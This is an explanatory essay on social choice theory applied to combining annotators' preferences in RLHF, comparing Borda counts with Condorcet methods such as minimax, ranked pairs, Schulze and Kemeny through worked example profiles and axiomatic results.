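# Borda counts, Condorcet methods and reward models: choosing a rule for aggregating human preferences

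## Writing human feedback down as votes

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine the preferences of a group's members into one collective decision. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet did early work on particular voting methods in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern form in 1951. The theory now also applies to training language models. Companies that build these models ask many people which of two answers is better, and train the model towards the answers people prefer. Those people often disagree, so the training has to combine their judgments, and any procedure that does this is a voting rule, whether or not the engineers chose it as one.

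### Profiles and pairwise matrices

The voters are annotators, people a developer recruits to compare responses, and the candidates are the possible responses to one prompt. If every voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, the full set of rankings is called a profile. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, distinguishes two kinds of function that can be applied to a profile. A social welfare function returns a ranking of all the candidates, while a social choice function returns one winner. Model training mostly needs the ranking, because it has to score every response.

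Two small profiles with three responses, A, B and C, will serve as examples throughout.

Profile 1: 60% of voters rank A>B>C, and 40% rank B>C>A.

Profile 2: 40% of voters rank A>B>C, 35% rank B>C>A, and 25% rank C>A>B.

P(A≻B) is the share of voters who prefer candidate A to candidate B. The pairwise matrix is the table of these shares for every pair of candidates. Each cell below gives the share of voters who prefer the row candidate to the column candidate.

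| Profile 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 1.00 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.00 | – |

| Profile 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.35 | – | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | – |

The majority margin of A over B is P(A≻B) minus P(B≻A). In Profile 1 the margins are 0.20 for A over B, 0.20 for A over C and 1.00 for B over C. In Profile 2 they are 0.30 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A, so the majorities form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. Each voter in Profile 2 has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when we combine the rankings.

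The matrix holds less information than the profile. If half the voters rank A>B>C and half rank C>B>A, every cell is 0.5. Every cell is also 0.5 if half rank B>A>C and half rank C>A>B, but B is the first choice of half the voters in this second profile and of none in the first. A rule that counts first places therefore needs the profile. Most of the methods surveyed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) take only the pairwise shares as input.

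### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training a language model on such votes. The developer takes a prompt x, samples two responses from a model, and asks an annotator which is better. Each annotator sees only a few pairs, and only a few annotators, sometimes just one, judge each pair. The developer therefore never has a profile of full rankings, only rough estimates of some cells of the pairwise matrix.

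The developer then fits a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives each response y to a prompt x a single number. The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y≻y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two equal scores give an even split. A gap of about 0.4 gives 60% to the higher response, and a gap of about 1.1 gives 75%. To find the scores, training minimises the logistic loss

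L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])),

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons, y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other one. Each term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator in fact made. It is close to zero when the preferred response already scores far higher, and large when the scores have the pair the wrong way round.

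In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, now called the policy π, to earn high rewards while staying close to the model it started from, π_base. The policy maximises, on average over prompts,

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. The ideal solution multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(β·r(x, y)) and rescales. If the base model produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.4, the higher-reward response becomes about 1.5 times as frequent as the other at β = 1 and about 55 times as frequent at β = 10. A slight error in combining the votes can therefore cause a large difference in behaviour, as Halpern and colleagues warn. A common variant, direct preference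 optimisation (DPO), fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Giving each response one number is a stronger assumption than it looks, because under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In Profile 2, the odds are 65 to 35 for A over B and 75 to 25 for B over C, so the model implies that about 85% of voters prefer A to C, but only 40% do. In Profile 1, everyone prefers B to C and most prefer A to B, so the model implies that practically everyone prefers A to C, but only 60% do. The loss still has a minimum in both cases, so training returns scores and a ranking without any indication that the assumption is false.

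### Error or a difference in values

A 60–40 split between two responses can be read as annotator error or as a difference in values. If it is error, one response is better by a standard all the annotators share, and some of them got it wrong. Bradley–Terry then models measurement noise, and more labels bring the scores closer to the truth. If it is a difference in values, the 40% made no mistake and want something else. More labels then only measure the split more exactly, and ranking the responses by a single score favors one group over the other. Standard RLHF treats the disagreement as error and the annotators as interchangeable.

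*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often annotators disagree, using the individual votes behind two public datasets whose makers had released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and the preferences were not all slight. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Weighted Cohen's kappa, an agreement score on which 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so it understated how much the annotators disagreed.

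Zhang and colleagues also sorted samples of diverging pairs by cause, and one pair could have several. The most common cause was length, with annotators wanting different amounts of detail in 38% of the cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32% respectively. In 20% and 22%, the prompt was vague and the two responses answered different versions of it. Hallucinations and other faults in a response, which one annotator may catch and another miss, appeared in 14% and 24%. These percentages come from small hand-labelled samples, and the labellers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). Even so, they make the error reading hard to defend as a general account. Most of the disagreement they record is about taste or how to interpret the prompt, rather than deep moral conflict, so the "values" in the values reading has to be taken broadly.

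The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. For example, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels from MultiPref gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed, and a similar probability on pairs where they diverged.

Sampling a wider range of people reveals sharper disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants differed even when they asked the same question, as in one cluster of near-identical prompts about whether God exists, which came from seven religious and seven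 irreligious participants. The collective ranking of the models also depended on who was sampled. Palm-2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of that may be chance, since random draws of 100 people also changed the order of the top ten. In the US sample, even the most popular model was rated highest in only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared.

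The study steered people towards values and controversial topics, so it will overstate disagreement on subjects such as cooking. The 45% figure is also a share of choices among up to four answers, so a model can fall below half and still beat every other model head to head.

Labels can also misrepresent what an annotator prefers. *Aggregation* lists fatigue late in a long session, the influence of earlier examples, and strategic answers as causes. Some disagreement between annotators is therefore noise, as is probably some of their agreement. When only one annotator labels each pair, as in much RLHF data, a developer cannot tell this noise from real preferences.

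### Arrow's theorem

Where people do want different things, it would be convenient to have one rule that behaves well on every profile. Arrow proved that a short list of mild-looking conditions cannot hold together. In the canonical version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are finitely many voters and at least three candidates, each voter has a ranking in which ties may occur, and a function assigns a collective preference to each profile. The conditions on the function are these:

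- Unrestricted Domain: it gives a result for every possible profile of rankings.
- Social Ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto (unanimity): if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the result ranks x strictly above y.
- Non-Dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the result follows on every profile, whatever the others want.
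- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: if every voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the collective order of x and y is the same in both.

Simple majority voting meets all five conditions when there are two candidates, but no function meets them all when there are three or more. Majority voting on each pair then fails only Social Ordering, as Profile 2 shows. Borda's rule, which gives points by position, always produces an ordering but violates Independence. Copying one designated annotator's ranking violates only Non-Dictatorship.

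Independence is the condition most theorists relax, and Profile 1 helps show why. Suppose the 40% who rank B>C>A change their minds about C and now rank B>A>C. They all still prefer B to A, so under Independence the collective order of A and B can't change. But their original ranking, with C between B and A, arguably gave some evidence of how much worse A was than B.

Giving up Independence still leaves many rules to choose from, and they conflict. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three rules pick three different winners. In the example, 4 voters rank A>B>C, 4 rank A>C>B, 9 rank B>C>A, 4 rank C>A>B and 2 rank C>B>A. Borda's rule orders the candidates C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, gives A, B, C.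 Ranked pairs, a Condorcet method that drops the weakest majority in a cycle, gives B, C, A.

A developer with three or more responses to rank therefore has to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and the theorem is no help in choosing which. Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgments, and some matter less in one setting than another. Unrestricted Domain, for instance, covers profiles that may never occur in practice. The framework also admits only rankings, so a developer can avoid the theorem by collecting ratings like those in PRISM, but then has to decide whether one person's 70 means the same as another's.

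### The case for social choice, and an objection to its input

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) was an early paper applying Arrow's theorem and a theorem of Amartya Sen's to RLHF. Sen showed that a rule that accepts every profile of preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee at most one person the final say over some choice in that person's own sphere. Conitzer and colleagues draw a more practical conclusion from the same literature. RLHF assumes one true reward function behind everybody's labels. When the labelers want different things, fitting that function is, in their view, a flawed and opaque vote, and they would rather hold the vote openly. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a rule that the developer has chosen and named combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. They expect this to produce fairer systems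 and broader public acceptance. They also expect better answers on matters of fact because a diverse group is less likely to miss something, an argument that relies on treating disagreement as error. They leave some design questions open, including whether every evaluator should have equal weight and whether the voters need to be people, since written principles could also rank responses.

Elections are an imperfect model for RLHF. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, the theory usually lets every voter rank all of them, and the process produces a winner. In RLHF, the possible responses are unlimited, evaluators who may not resemble the public see only a handful, and the process must produce a function that can score responses nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig therefore separate the problem of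 generalising from judged responses to new ones from that of aggregating across people who disagree, and they find that RLHF research has focused almost entirely on generalising. Voting axioms need restating before they apply to RLHF. Unanimity, for example, must cover responses that no annotator saw, while the requirement that a majority's first choice win has no clear counterpart. Halpern and colleagues add that users interact with the policy trained on the reward model, not the reward model itself, and that this policy can misbehave even if the reward model's scores satisfy every desired axiom.

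The two position papers disagree about strategic voting. Conitzer and colleagues consider it a relevant concern, while Dai and Fleisig think it is less pressing when there are so many candidates and the outcome is a set of scores. Neither paper settles the question. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues counted three position papers that supported an axiomatic approach to RLHF and noted that none contained technical results. The technical work has since grown, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) observes that most of it still treats candidates as a classic election would, as separate items with no structure relating them.

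A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to count. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that annotators in RLHF mostly do not report what they themselves would like. They apply a standard, judging which response is more helpful or less harmful as the developer asks. The sum of such judgments need not measure anyone's welfare. If most annotators are blind to some form of discrimination, an equal-weight count will reflect that blindness. Or suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are poor evidence about whether the model should do it, even if they are decent evidence about enjoyment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might reasonably have a veto. They would align each system with norms for its particular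 role, negotiated by the affected parties, and use preferences only as evidence about those norms.

The argument is persuasive about what a label means, and it bears on who should vote and with what weight, but it does less to remove the need for an aggregation rule. People who negotiate norms will disagree about them too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that people may not reach agreement, and they then rely partly on the norms people would hypothetically accept, which somebody has to work out. Their suggestions for harmfulness labels, such as picking the annotators most exposed to a harm or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly, are also aggregation rules, and we can check their strengths and defects in the same way as Borda's.

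## Computing Borda scores and checking their axioms

A positional scoring rule assigns points to each place in a voter's ranking, adds up each candidate's points, and orders the candidates by their totals. With m candidates, the points are s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_m, and first place must be worth more than last. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other. Borda's rule gives m−1 points for first place, m−2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. The textbook chapter *Social Choice* defines Borda's rule as giving a candidate k points from each voter who ranks it above exactly k others.

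### Two ways to compute the score

We can compute Borda scores from the rankings or from the pairwise matrix. The table shows both calculations for the two example profiles, in points per voter.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1, from ranks | 0.6×2 + 0.4×0 = 1.2 | 0.6×1 + 0.4×2 = 1.4 | 0.6×0 + 0.4×1 = 0.4 |
| Profile 1, from pairs | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.2 | 0.40 + 1.00 = 1.4 | 0.40 + 0.00 = 0.4 |
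| Profile 2, from ranks | 0.4×2 + 0.35×0 + 0.25×1 = 1.05 | 0.4×1 + 0.35×2 + 0.25×0 = 1.10 | 0.4×0 + 0.35×1 + 0.25×2 = 0.85 |
| Profile 2, from pairs | 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05 | 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10 | 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 |

The results agree because a voter gives a candidate one point for each rival she ranks below it, and each of those rivals is one pairwise comparison the candidate wins on her ballot. Adding up these wins by voter or by rival gives the same total. Dividing the score by m−1 gives the candidate's average share of support, which in Profile 1 is 0.70 for B and 0.60 for A. B wins Profile 1 even though 60% of voters rank A first. B also wins Profile 2, where 65% of voters prefer A to B.

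Borda is the only scoring rule that we can compute from pairwise shares alone, a known result that Nehring (2018) restates in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*. The two earlier profiles with 0.5 in every cell show why. One is split evenly between A>B>C and C>B>A, the other between B>A>C and C>A>B. If first, second and third place earn s₁, s₂ and s₃ points, then in the first profile B's average score is s₂ and A's is (s₁ + s₃)/2. In the second profile, A and B swap scores. A rule computed from the matrix must order A and B the same way in both profiles, so their scores must be equal, which puts s₂ halfway between s₁ and s₃. With more candidates, the same argument works for any three neighbouring places if the other candidates stay where they are, so all the points must be equally spaced.

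Plurality assigns 1, 0 and 0 points, which breaks this condition, so a developer can't determine the plurality winner from the pairwise shares, no matter how precisely they measure them.

### What Borda satisfies

Most of Borda's good properties come from adding points across ballots. Borda satisfies Pareto optimality because if every voter prefers A to B, every voter gives A at least one more point than B, so A finishes ahead. It is also monotonic, since moving A up on a ballot gives A more points and gives no rival more, so the change cannot hurt A.

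Reinforcement means that if two groups choose the same winner, the combined group chooses it too. Borda satisfies this because its scores add up, so if A has the highest total among American annotators and among British ones, it has the highest total among all of them. Participation means that voting never hurts the voter. If A would win without a voter's ballot and she prefers A to B, her ballot gives A more points than B, so it can't put B ahead. Her ballot can therefore change the winner only to someone she likes better. No Condorcet-consistent rule guarantees participation when there are four or more candidates, a failure called the no-show paradox.

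The other scoring rules have these properties too, with a small exception for unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B but nobody ranks either of them first, plurality gives both zero points.

Borda is also the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate that loses to every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. The two shares of support in each pair sum to 1, so the average share over all candidates is one half. A Condorcet loser has less than half against every opponent, so its average is below one half and some other candidate's must be above it. Plurality can elect a Condorcet loser. If 40% of voters rank A>B>C, 35% rank B>C>A and 25% rank C>B>A, plurality elects A, although 60% prefer B to A and 60% prefer C to A. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, credit Okamoto and Sakai with the proof that Borda is the only scoring rule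 with this guarantee. The same averaging shows that a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, so it can't finish last, though it can miss first place, as A does in Profile 1.

### Young's theorems

The economist Peyton Young showed that reinforcement, which he called consistency, separates scoring rules from all others. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) summarises his 1975 theorem, which concerns rules that have Arrow's unrestricted domain and meet three further conditions. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if voters exchange ballots. Neutrality means that renaming the candidates on every ballot changes the result only by the same renaming. Consistency means that a candidate that comes top in each of several separate groups of voters also comes top when the groups are combined.

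Any rule that is anonymous, neutral and consistent is a scoring rule. (A strict statement adds a continuity condition, because otherwise a second set of points could break ties left by the first.) Anonymity rules out extra weight for some voters, and neutrality rules out bonus points for some candidates. Consistency is the main restriction, and anyone who wants to treat voters and candidates equally without using a scoring rule has to give up consistency.

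Young's 1974 theorem shows that Borda is the only voting rule that satisfies four axioms, which Goto and Nakada list as neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness requires that when there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins. Cancellation requires that all candidates tie if every majority margin is zero. Consistency is slightly stricter here, and requires that if two groups have any winners in common, exactly those candidates win when the groups are merged.

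A rule that satisfies consistency and cancellation depends only on the pairwise majority margins. To prove this, let P and P′ be two profiles with the same margins, and let Q be P with every ballot reversed. Merging Q with either P or P′ gives zero margins everywhere, so by cancellation each merged profile is a complete tie. By consistency, adding the tied profile P′ + Q to P keeps the winners of P, and adding the tied profile P + Q to P′ keeps the winners of P′. Both additions produce the same profile, so P and P′ have the same winners. Among scoring rules, only Borda, Borda run backwards and the rule that always declares a tie depend only on the margins, and faithfulness excludes the last two.

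Cancellation is the axiom most open to question, because it forces a three-way tie under Borda when half the voters rank A>B>C and half rank C>B>A. Someone who values compromise for its own sake would want B to win, since nobody ranks it last, while someone who cares about first choices would put B at the bottom, since nobody ranks it first.

Nitzan and Rubinstein's *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* derives the Borda rule from neutrality, consistency, cancellation and monotonicity, without assuming that individual preferences are transitive. This is useful when annotators compare responses two at a time, because they may contradict themselves. Borda scores can still be computed from their pairwise answers, whereas assigning points by rank requires a consistent ranking from each annotator.

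### What Borda fails

Profile 1 shows four failures of the Borda count. A loses even though 60% of voters rank it first, so Borda violates the majority criterion, which requires that a candidate win if more than half the voters rank it first. A also beats B and C 60–40 head to head, so Borda is not Condorcet-consistent.

The Borda count also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the 40% switch from B>C>A to B>A>C, A's score rises from 1.2 to 1.6 while B's stays at 1.4, so A overtakes B even though no voter has changed their ranking of A against B.

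The fourth axiom Borda fails is clone independence. C stands directly below B on every ballot, as an inferior near-copy of B would. Without C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4. With C, B wins, because the 40% of voters who prefer B give it two points more than A, while the 60% who prefer A give A only one point more than B. In general, if a share p of voters prefers A to B, B wins once the number of inferior copies exceeds (2p − 1)/(1 − p). That takes one copy at p = 0.6 and nine at p = 0.9. This is a practical worry when a language model generates several similar responses to one prompt.

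Nehring considers this sensitivity a serious defect. He argues that adding enough well-chosen inferior options can make any candidate the Borda winner, unless another candidate beats it unanimously. His remedy weights each comparison with a rival by the share of voters who rank that rival first. In Profile 1, C gets weight zero, A scores 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, and B scores 0.6 × (−0.20) = −0.12, so A wins. But this rule needs first-place counts, which the pairwise matrix doesn't contain, and it too can fail to elect a Condorcet winner.

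Other points for the three places would not make a scoring rule Condorcet-consistent. Take seven voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A>B>C |
| 2 | B>C>A |
| 1 | B>A>C |
| 1 | C>A>B |

A beats B and C by 4 to 3 each, so A is the Condorcet winner. A has three first places, two second places and two third places, scoring 3s₁ + 2s₂ + 2s₃. B has three first places, three second places and one third place, scoring 3s₁ + 3s₂ + s₃. B's lead over A is s₂ − s₃, which cannot be negative because a lower place never earns more points than a higher one. B wins whenever second place is worth more than third, and otherwise A and B tie, so no scoring rule elects A alone. Under Borda, the totals are A 8, B 9 and C 4. Adding more candidates at the bottom of every ballot extends the proof to longer lists.

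### Maskin's defence

Maskin accepts that Borda violates Arrow's independence condition but argues that the condition is too strong. The usual justification for the condition is that it prevents vote splitting. In his example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump>Kasich>Rubio, 25% rank Rubio>Kasich>Trump and 35% rank Kasich>Trump>Rubio. Trump wins under plurality although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because the voters who rank Rubio first would otherwise rank Kasich first. Independence prevents such vote splitting, but it also stops a rule from using any information about how strongly people prefer one candidate to another.

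Rankings contain some information about how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. Suppose an observer knows nothing about candidates A, B and C, so swapping their names doesn't change the probabilities he assigns to a voter's utilities. Call her utilities r, t and s, from highest to lowest. If she ranks C between A and B, the gap between A and B is r − s. If she ranks C above both, the gap is only t − s, and if she ranks C below both, it is only r − t. Each candidate is equally likely to have each of the three utilities, so the expected gap is larger when C is in between.

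Maskin therefore proposes modified independence. If each voter keeps A and B in the same order across two profiles, with the same number of candidates between them, the collective order of A and B must also stay the same. Borda satisfies this because the difference between a voter's points for A and for B depends only on that order and that number. Modified independence permits the reversal in Profile 1, since the 40% moved C out from between B and A. Plurality still violates the axiom. In Maskin's primary election example, the Rubio voters could move Rubio from first place to last without changing the number of candidates between Kasich and Trump, and that would change the plurality winner.

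Maskin's theorem concerns continuous rules, in which a gradual change in the votes cannot reverse two candidates without passing through a tie. Such a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, modified independence and two further axioms, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency, if and only if it is Borda. Positive responsiveness means that if A rises relative to B on some ballots, A does not fall relative to B in the result, and a tie between them breaks in A's favour. Ranking consistency means that if several groups separately produce the same strict ranking, its top candidate is also top when their votes are combined. Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's consistency, and Maskin knows of no rule in use that violates it.

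Profile 2 shows the central idea of the proof because its voters hold only the three rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Suppose first that a third of the voters held each. If the result put A above B, we could rename A as B, B as C and C as A. Each ranking would still have a third of the voters, so the result would also have to put B above C, and C above A. A ranking can't contain such a cycle, so A and B must tie.

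Two of the three rankings place A directly above B, and the third, B>C>A, places B above A with one candidate between them. Under modified independence, the order of A and B can therefore depend only on the share of voters who hold B>C>A. A and B tie when that share is one third. By positive responsiveness, B leads if the share is larger and A leads if it is smaller. In Profile 2 the share is 35%, so B must rank above A even though 65% of voters prefer A. The same steps put A above C and B above C, which completes the Borda order. For other profiles, Maskin breaks each Borda tie into symmetrical pieces and combines them using ranking consistency and continuity.

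Later work has made the minor axioms less important. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy modified independence and the usual fairness conditions but are far from Borda, so Maskin's theorem does need something like ranking consistency in that case. For four or more candidates, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, modified independence and Pareto optimality are enough to single out Borda. This result holds for finitely many voters, whereas Maskin assumes a continuum. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends Maskin's theorem to finite groups by adding an axiom that small changes in preferences should not sway the result too much. How to score ties on individual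 ballots, which annotators often want to give, remains an open question. Maskin conjectures that tied candidates should split the points, and he cites a proof for three candidates.

So anyone who wants a different rule for four or more responses, and accepts the basic fairness conditions, has to reject modified independence, and there are good reasons to do so. Maskin's observer knows nothing about the candidates, which is reasonable for someone choosing a rule before seeing any of them. But once we know that C is a near-copy of B, we learn very little about how much voters dislike A from the 40% of ballots that place C between B and A. As Nehring says, a third candidate may carry little or no information about the other two.

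Borda also relies on comparisons between voters that the intensity argument does not justify. It lets one voter who ranks A two places above B cancel two voters who each rank B one place above A. Maskin acknowledges that such comparisons appear in none of his axioms but follow from the axioms together. The observer's reasoning shows that, for a given voter, a gap with a candidate inside it is larger on average, but not that different voters' gaps are the same size.

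Maskin's claim that modified independence rules out spoilers depends on a narrow definition. For him, C spoils the election for A if A beats B when everybody ranks C last, but B beats A once some voters move C to the top. Nobody ranks C first in Profile 1, so C is not a spoiler by this definition. But if everybody ranked C last, A would win by 1.6 to 1.4, and B wins only because 40% place C between B and A. Most people would call a hopeless candidate that changes the winner a spoiler. Borda stops a weak candidate from taking votes from a similar one but still lets it help the similar one, which is why clones are a problem.

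*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens Arrow's condition in a different way, replacing it with Coherent IIA. Together with five widely satisfied axioms, Coherent IIA leads to Split Cycle, a method based on majority comparisons. Maskin's theorem is therefore a strong argument for Borda only if one already thinks the number of candidates ranked between two others should count.

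### Compromise or blandness

Supporters of Borda say that it rewards broad acceptability. In Nehring's example, every voter ranks the same option second, and the voters divide their first places equally among the others. With ten others, 90% of voters prefer the common second choice to any given rival. Borda elects it, but plurality and instant runoff can't, because nobody ranks it first. It is hard to call that winner bland in any bad sense. Condorcet methods also elect it, though, so the example does not favour Borda over them.

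The charge of blandness applies when a majority prefers something else. Suppose there are eleven responses, 85% of annotators rank A first and the other 15% rank it last, and everybody ranks a cautious response D second. A scores 8.5 points per voter and D scores 9, so D wins even though most annotators prefer A. With m candidates, a universal second choice beats a candidate that a share p ranks first and the rest rank last whenever p is below (m − 2)/(m − 1). That limit is 50% with three candidates and 90% with eleven, so a developer who samples more responses per prompt makes it easier for a safe second choice to win.

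Whether D is a good compromise depends on how much annotators like it. If each annotator's favourite is worth 1 and their least favourite 0, A is worth 0.85 on average, and D is the better choice only if its average value is higher. Borda in effect values D at 0.9, because second place out of eleven earns nine of the ten possible points. If D is a hedged answer that annotators value at 0.6 and that comes second only because the other nine are poor, Borda picks the worse answer, and we can't tell this from the rankings alone.

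Ratings could in principle show how strong a preference is, but Maskin doubts that they would be reliable. We can test whether someone prefers A to B by offering them the choice, but he knows of no comparable test for how strongly they prefer it. He adds that voters who rate candidates have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two. Rankings have a related weakness when there are three or more, since a voter can rank a strong rival last to make a slight preference count as a large one.

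## Computing Condorcet methods and checking their axioms

A Condorcet method is a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In Profile 1, every Condorcet method elects A, whereas Borda elects B. Condorcet methods can elect different candidates only when no candidate beats all the others. Profile 2 has no such candidate, because A beats B by 0.30, B beats C by 0.50 and C beats A by 0.20. Any ranking of the three has to overrule at least one majority, and the methods differ in how they determine which.

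All the methods below need only the majority margins, so a developer can compute them from the same pairwise matrix as the Borda scores.

### Copeland and minimax

Copeland's rule scores a candidate by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. In Profile 1, A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −2. In Profile 2, each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three tie at 0. The size of a majority doesn't affect the score, so a 51–49 result counts as much as a unanimous one. With few annotators per pair, one changed vote can therefore move both candidates' scores by two points.

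Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. In Profile 2, A loses to C by 0.20, B loses to A by 0.30 and C loses to B by 0.50, so A wins. Its ranking below first place is less reliable. If 90% of voters prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C and 55% prefer B to C, the majorities give A>B>C without a cycle. Minimax still puts C second, because C's worst defeat is by 0.10 and B's is by 0.80.

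*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists three objections to minimax. J. H. Smith objected that the winner can come from outside the top set, the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside the group. Nicolaus Tideman objected that a party can exploit the rule by nominating many similar candidates. Donald Saari objected that the same candidate can win both before and after every voter reverses her ranking, which makes that candidate both the best and the worst.

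Adding one candidate to Profile 2 produces all three problems. Suppose 45% of voters rank a new candidate D first and the other 55% rank it last. D loses to A, B and C by 0.10 each, which is smaller than A's worst defeat, so minimax elects D even though D is a Condorcet loser. A would have won if B and C had not stood. If all the voters reverse their ballots, 55% rank D first, so D wins again.

### Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny

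Ranked pairs, which Tideman published in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In Profile 2, it accepts B over C (0.50) and then A over B (0.30). It rejects C over A (0.20) because the first two majorities already place A above C. The result is A>B>C.

Schulze's method compares candidates through chains of majorities. A path from X to Y is a chain in which each candidate beats the next, and its strength is the smallest margin in the chain. X ranks above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path back. In Profile 2:

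- A reaches B directly with strength 0.30. B reaches A only through C, with strength 0.20.
- A reaches C through B with strength 0.30. C reaches A directly with strength 0.20.
- B reaches C directly with strength 0.50. C reaches B only through A, with strength 0.20.

The result is again A>B>C. Schulze presents his method as a slight modification of minimax that avoids the three objections, and cites simulations in which the two methods agreed almost 99% of the time. By his count, more than 200 organisations use it, including the Debian software project. The order it produces never contains a cycle, and *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) restates his result that there is a single winner whenever all the margins differ. Voters don't need to compare every pair, which suits annotators who see only a few responses.

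John Kemeny's 1959 method scores each full ranking by summing P(X≻Y) over all pairs in which the ranking places X above Y, then chooses the ranking with the highest score. In Profile 2, A>B>C scores 0.65 + 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.80. B>C>A scores 1.70, C>A>B and B>A>C score 1.50 each, and the other two rankings score less. Kemeny's method also chooses A>B>C, but by a narrow margin over B>C>A, which puts the Borda winner first.

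### Where the methods disagree

With three candidates and no equal margins, minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny always elect the same candidate, because the only possible cycle has one weakest majority and they all set it aside. Four candidates are enough to separate them. Take thirteen voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A>B>C>D |
| 4 | B>C>D>A |
| 2 | D>A>B>C |
| 2 | D>B>A>C |

B beats C by 13 votes. A beats C, B beats D and C beats D, each by 5 votes. D beats A by 3, and A beats B by 1.

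Ranked pairs accepts the four largest majorities, which put A above C and C above D. It must then reject D over A, but it accepts A over B, giving A>B>C>D. Kemeny gives the same ranking, which agrees with 52 of the voters' 78 pairwise preferences, against 51 for B>A>C>D. Minimax elects B, whose only defeat is by a single vote. Schulze also elects B, because the path from B to A through D has strength 3, while the only path from A to B is the direct one, with strength 1.

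| Rule | Winner in Profile 2 | Winner with thirteen voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | B |
| Copeland | A, B and C tie | A and B tie |
| Minimax | A | B |
| Ranked pairs | A | A |
| Schulze | A | B |
| Kemeny | A | A |
| Split Cycle | A | A and B tie |

All thirteen voters rank C below B, yet C's entry changes the winner from B to A under both ranked pairs and Kemeny. Without C, the other three candidates form a cycle in which A's one-vote win over B is the weakest majority, so both methods overrule it and elect B. C's entry creates a second cycle, of A, C and D, in which D's win over A is the weakest majority. Overruling that result lets A finish first. Under Borda, an inferior candidate can help the one it resembles, but here C hurts B, the candidate directly above it on most ballots.

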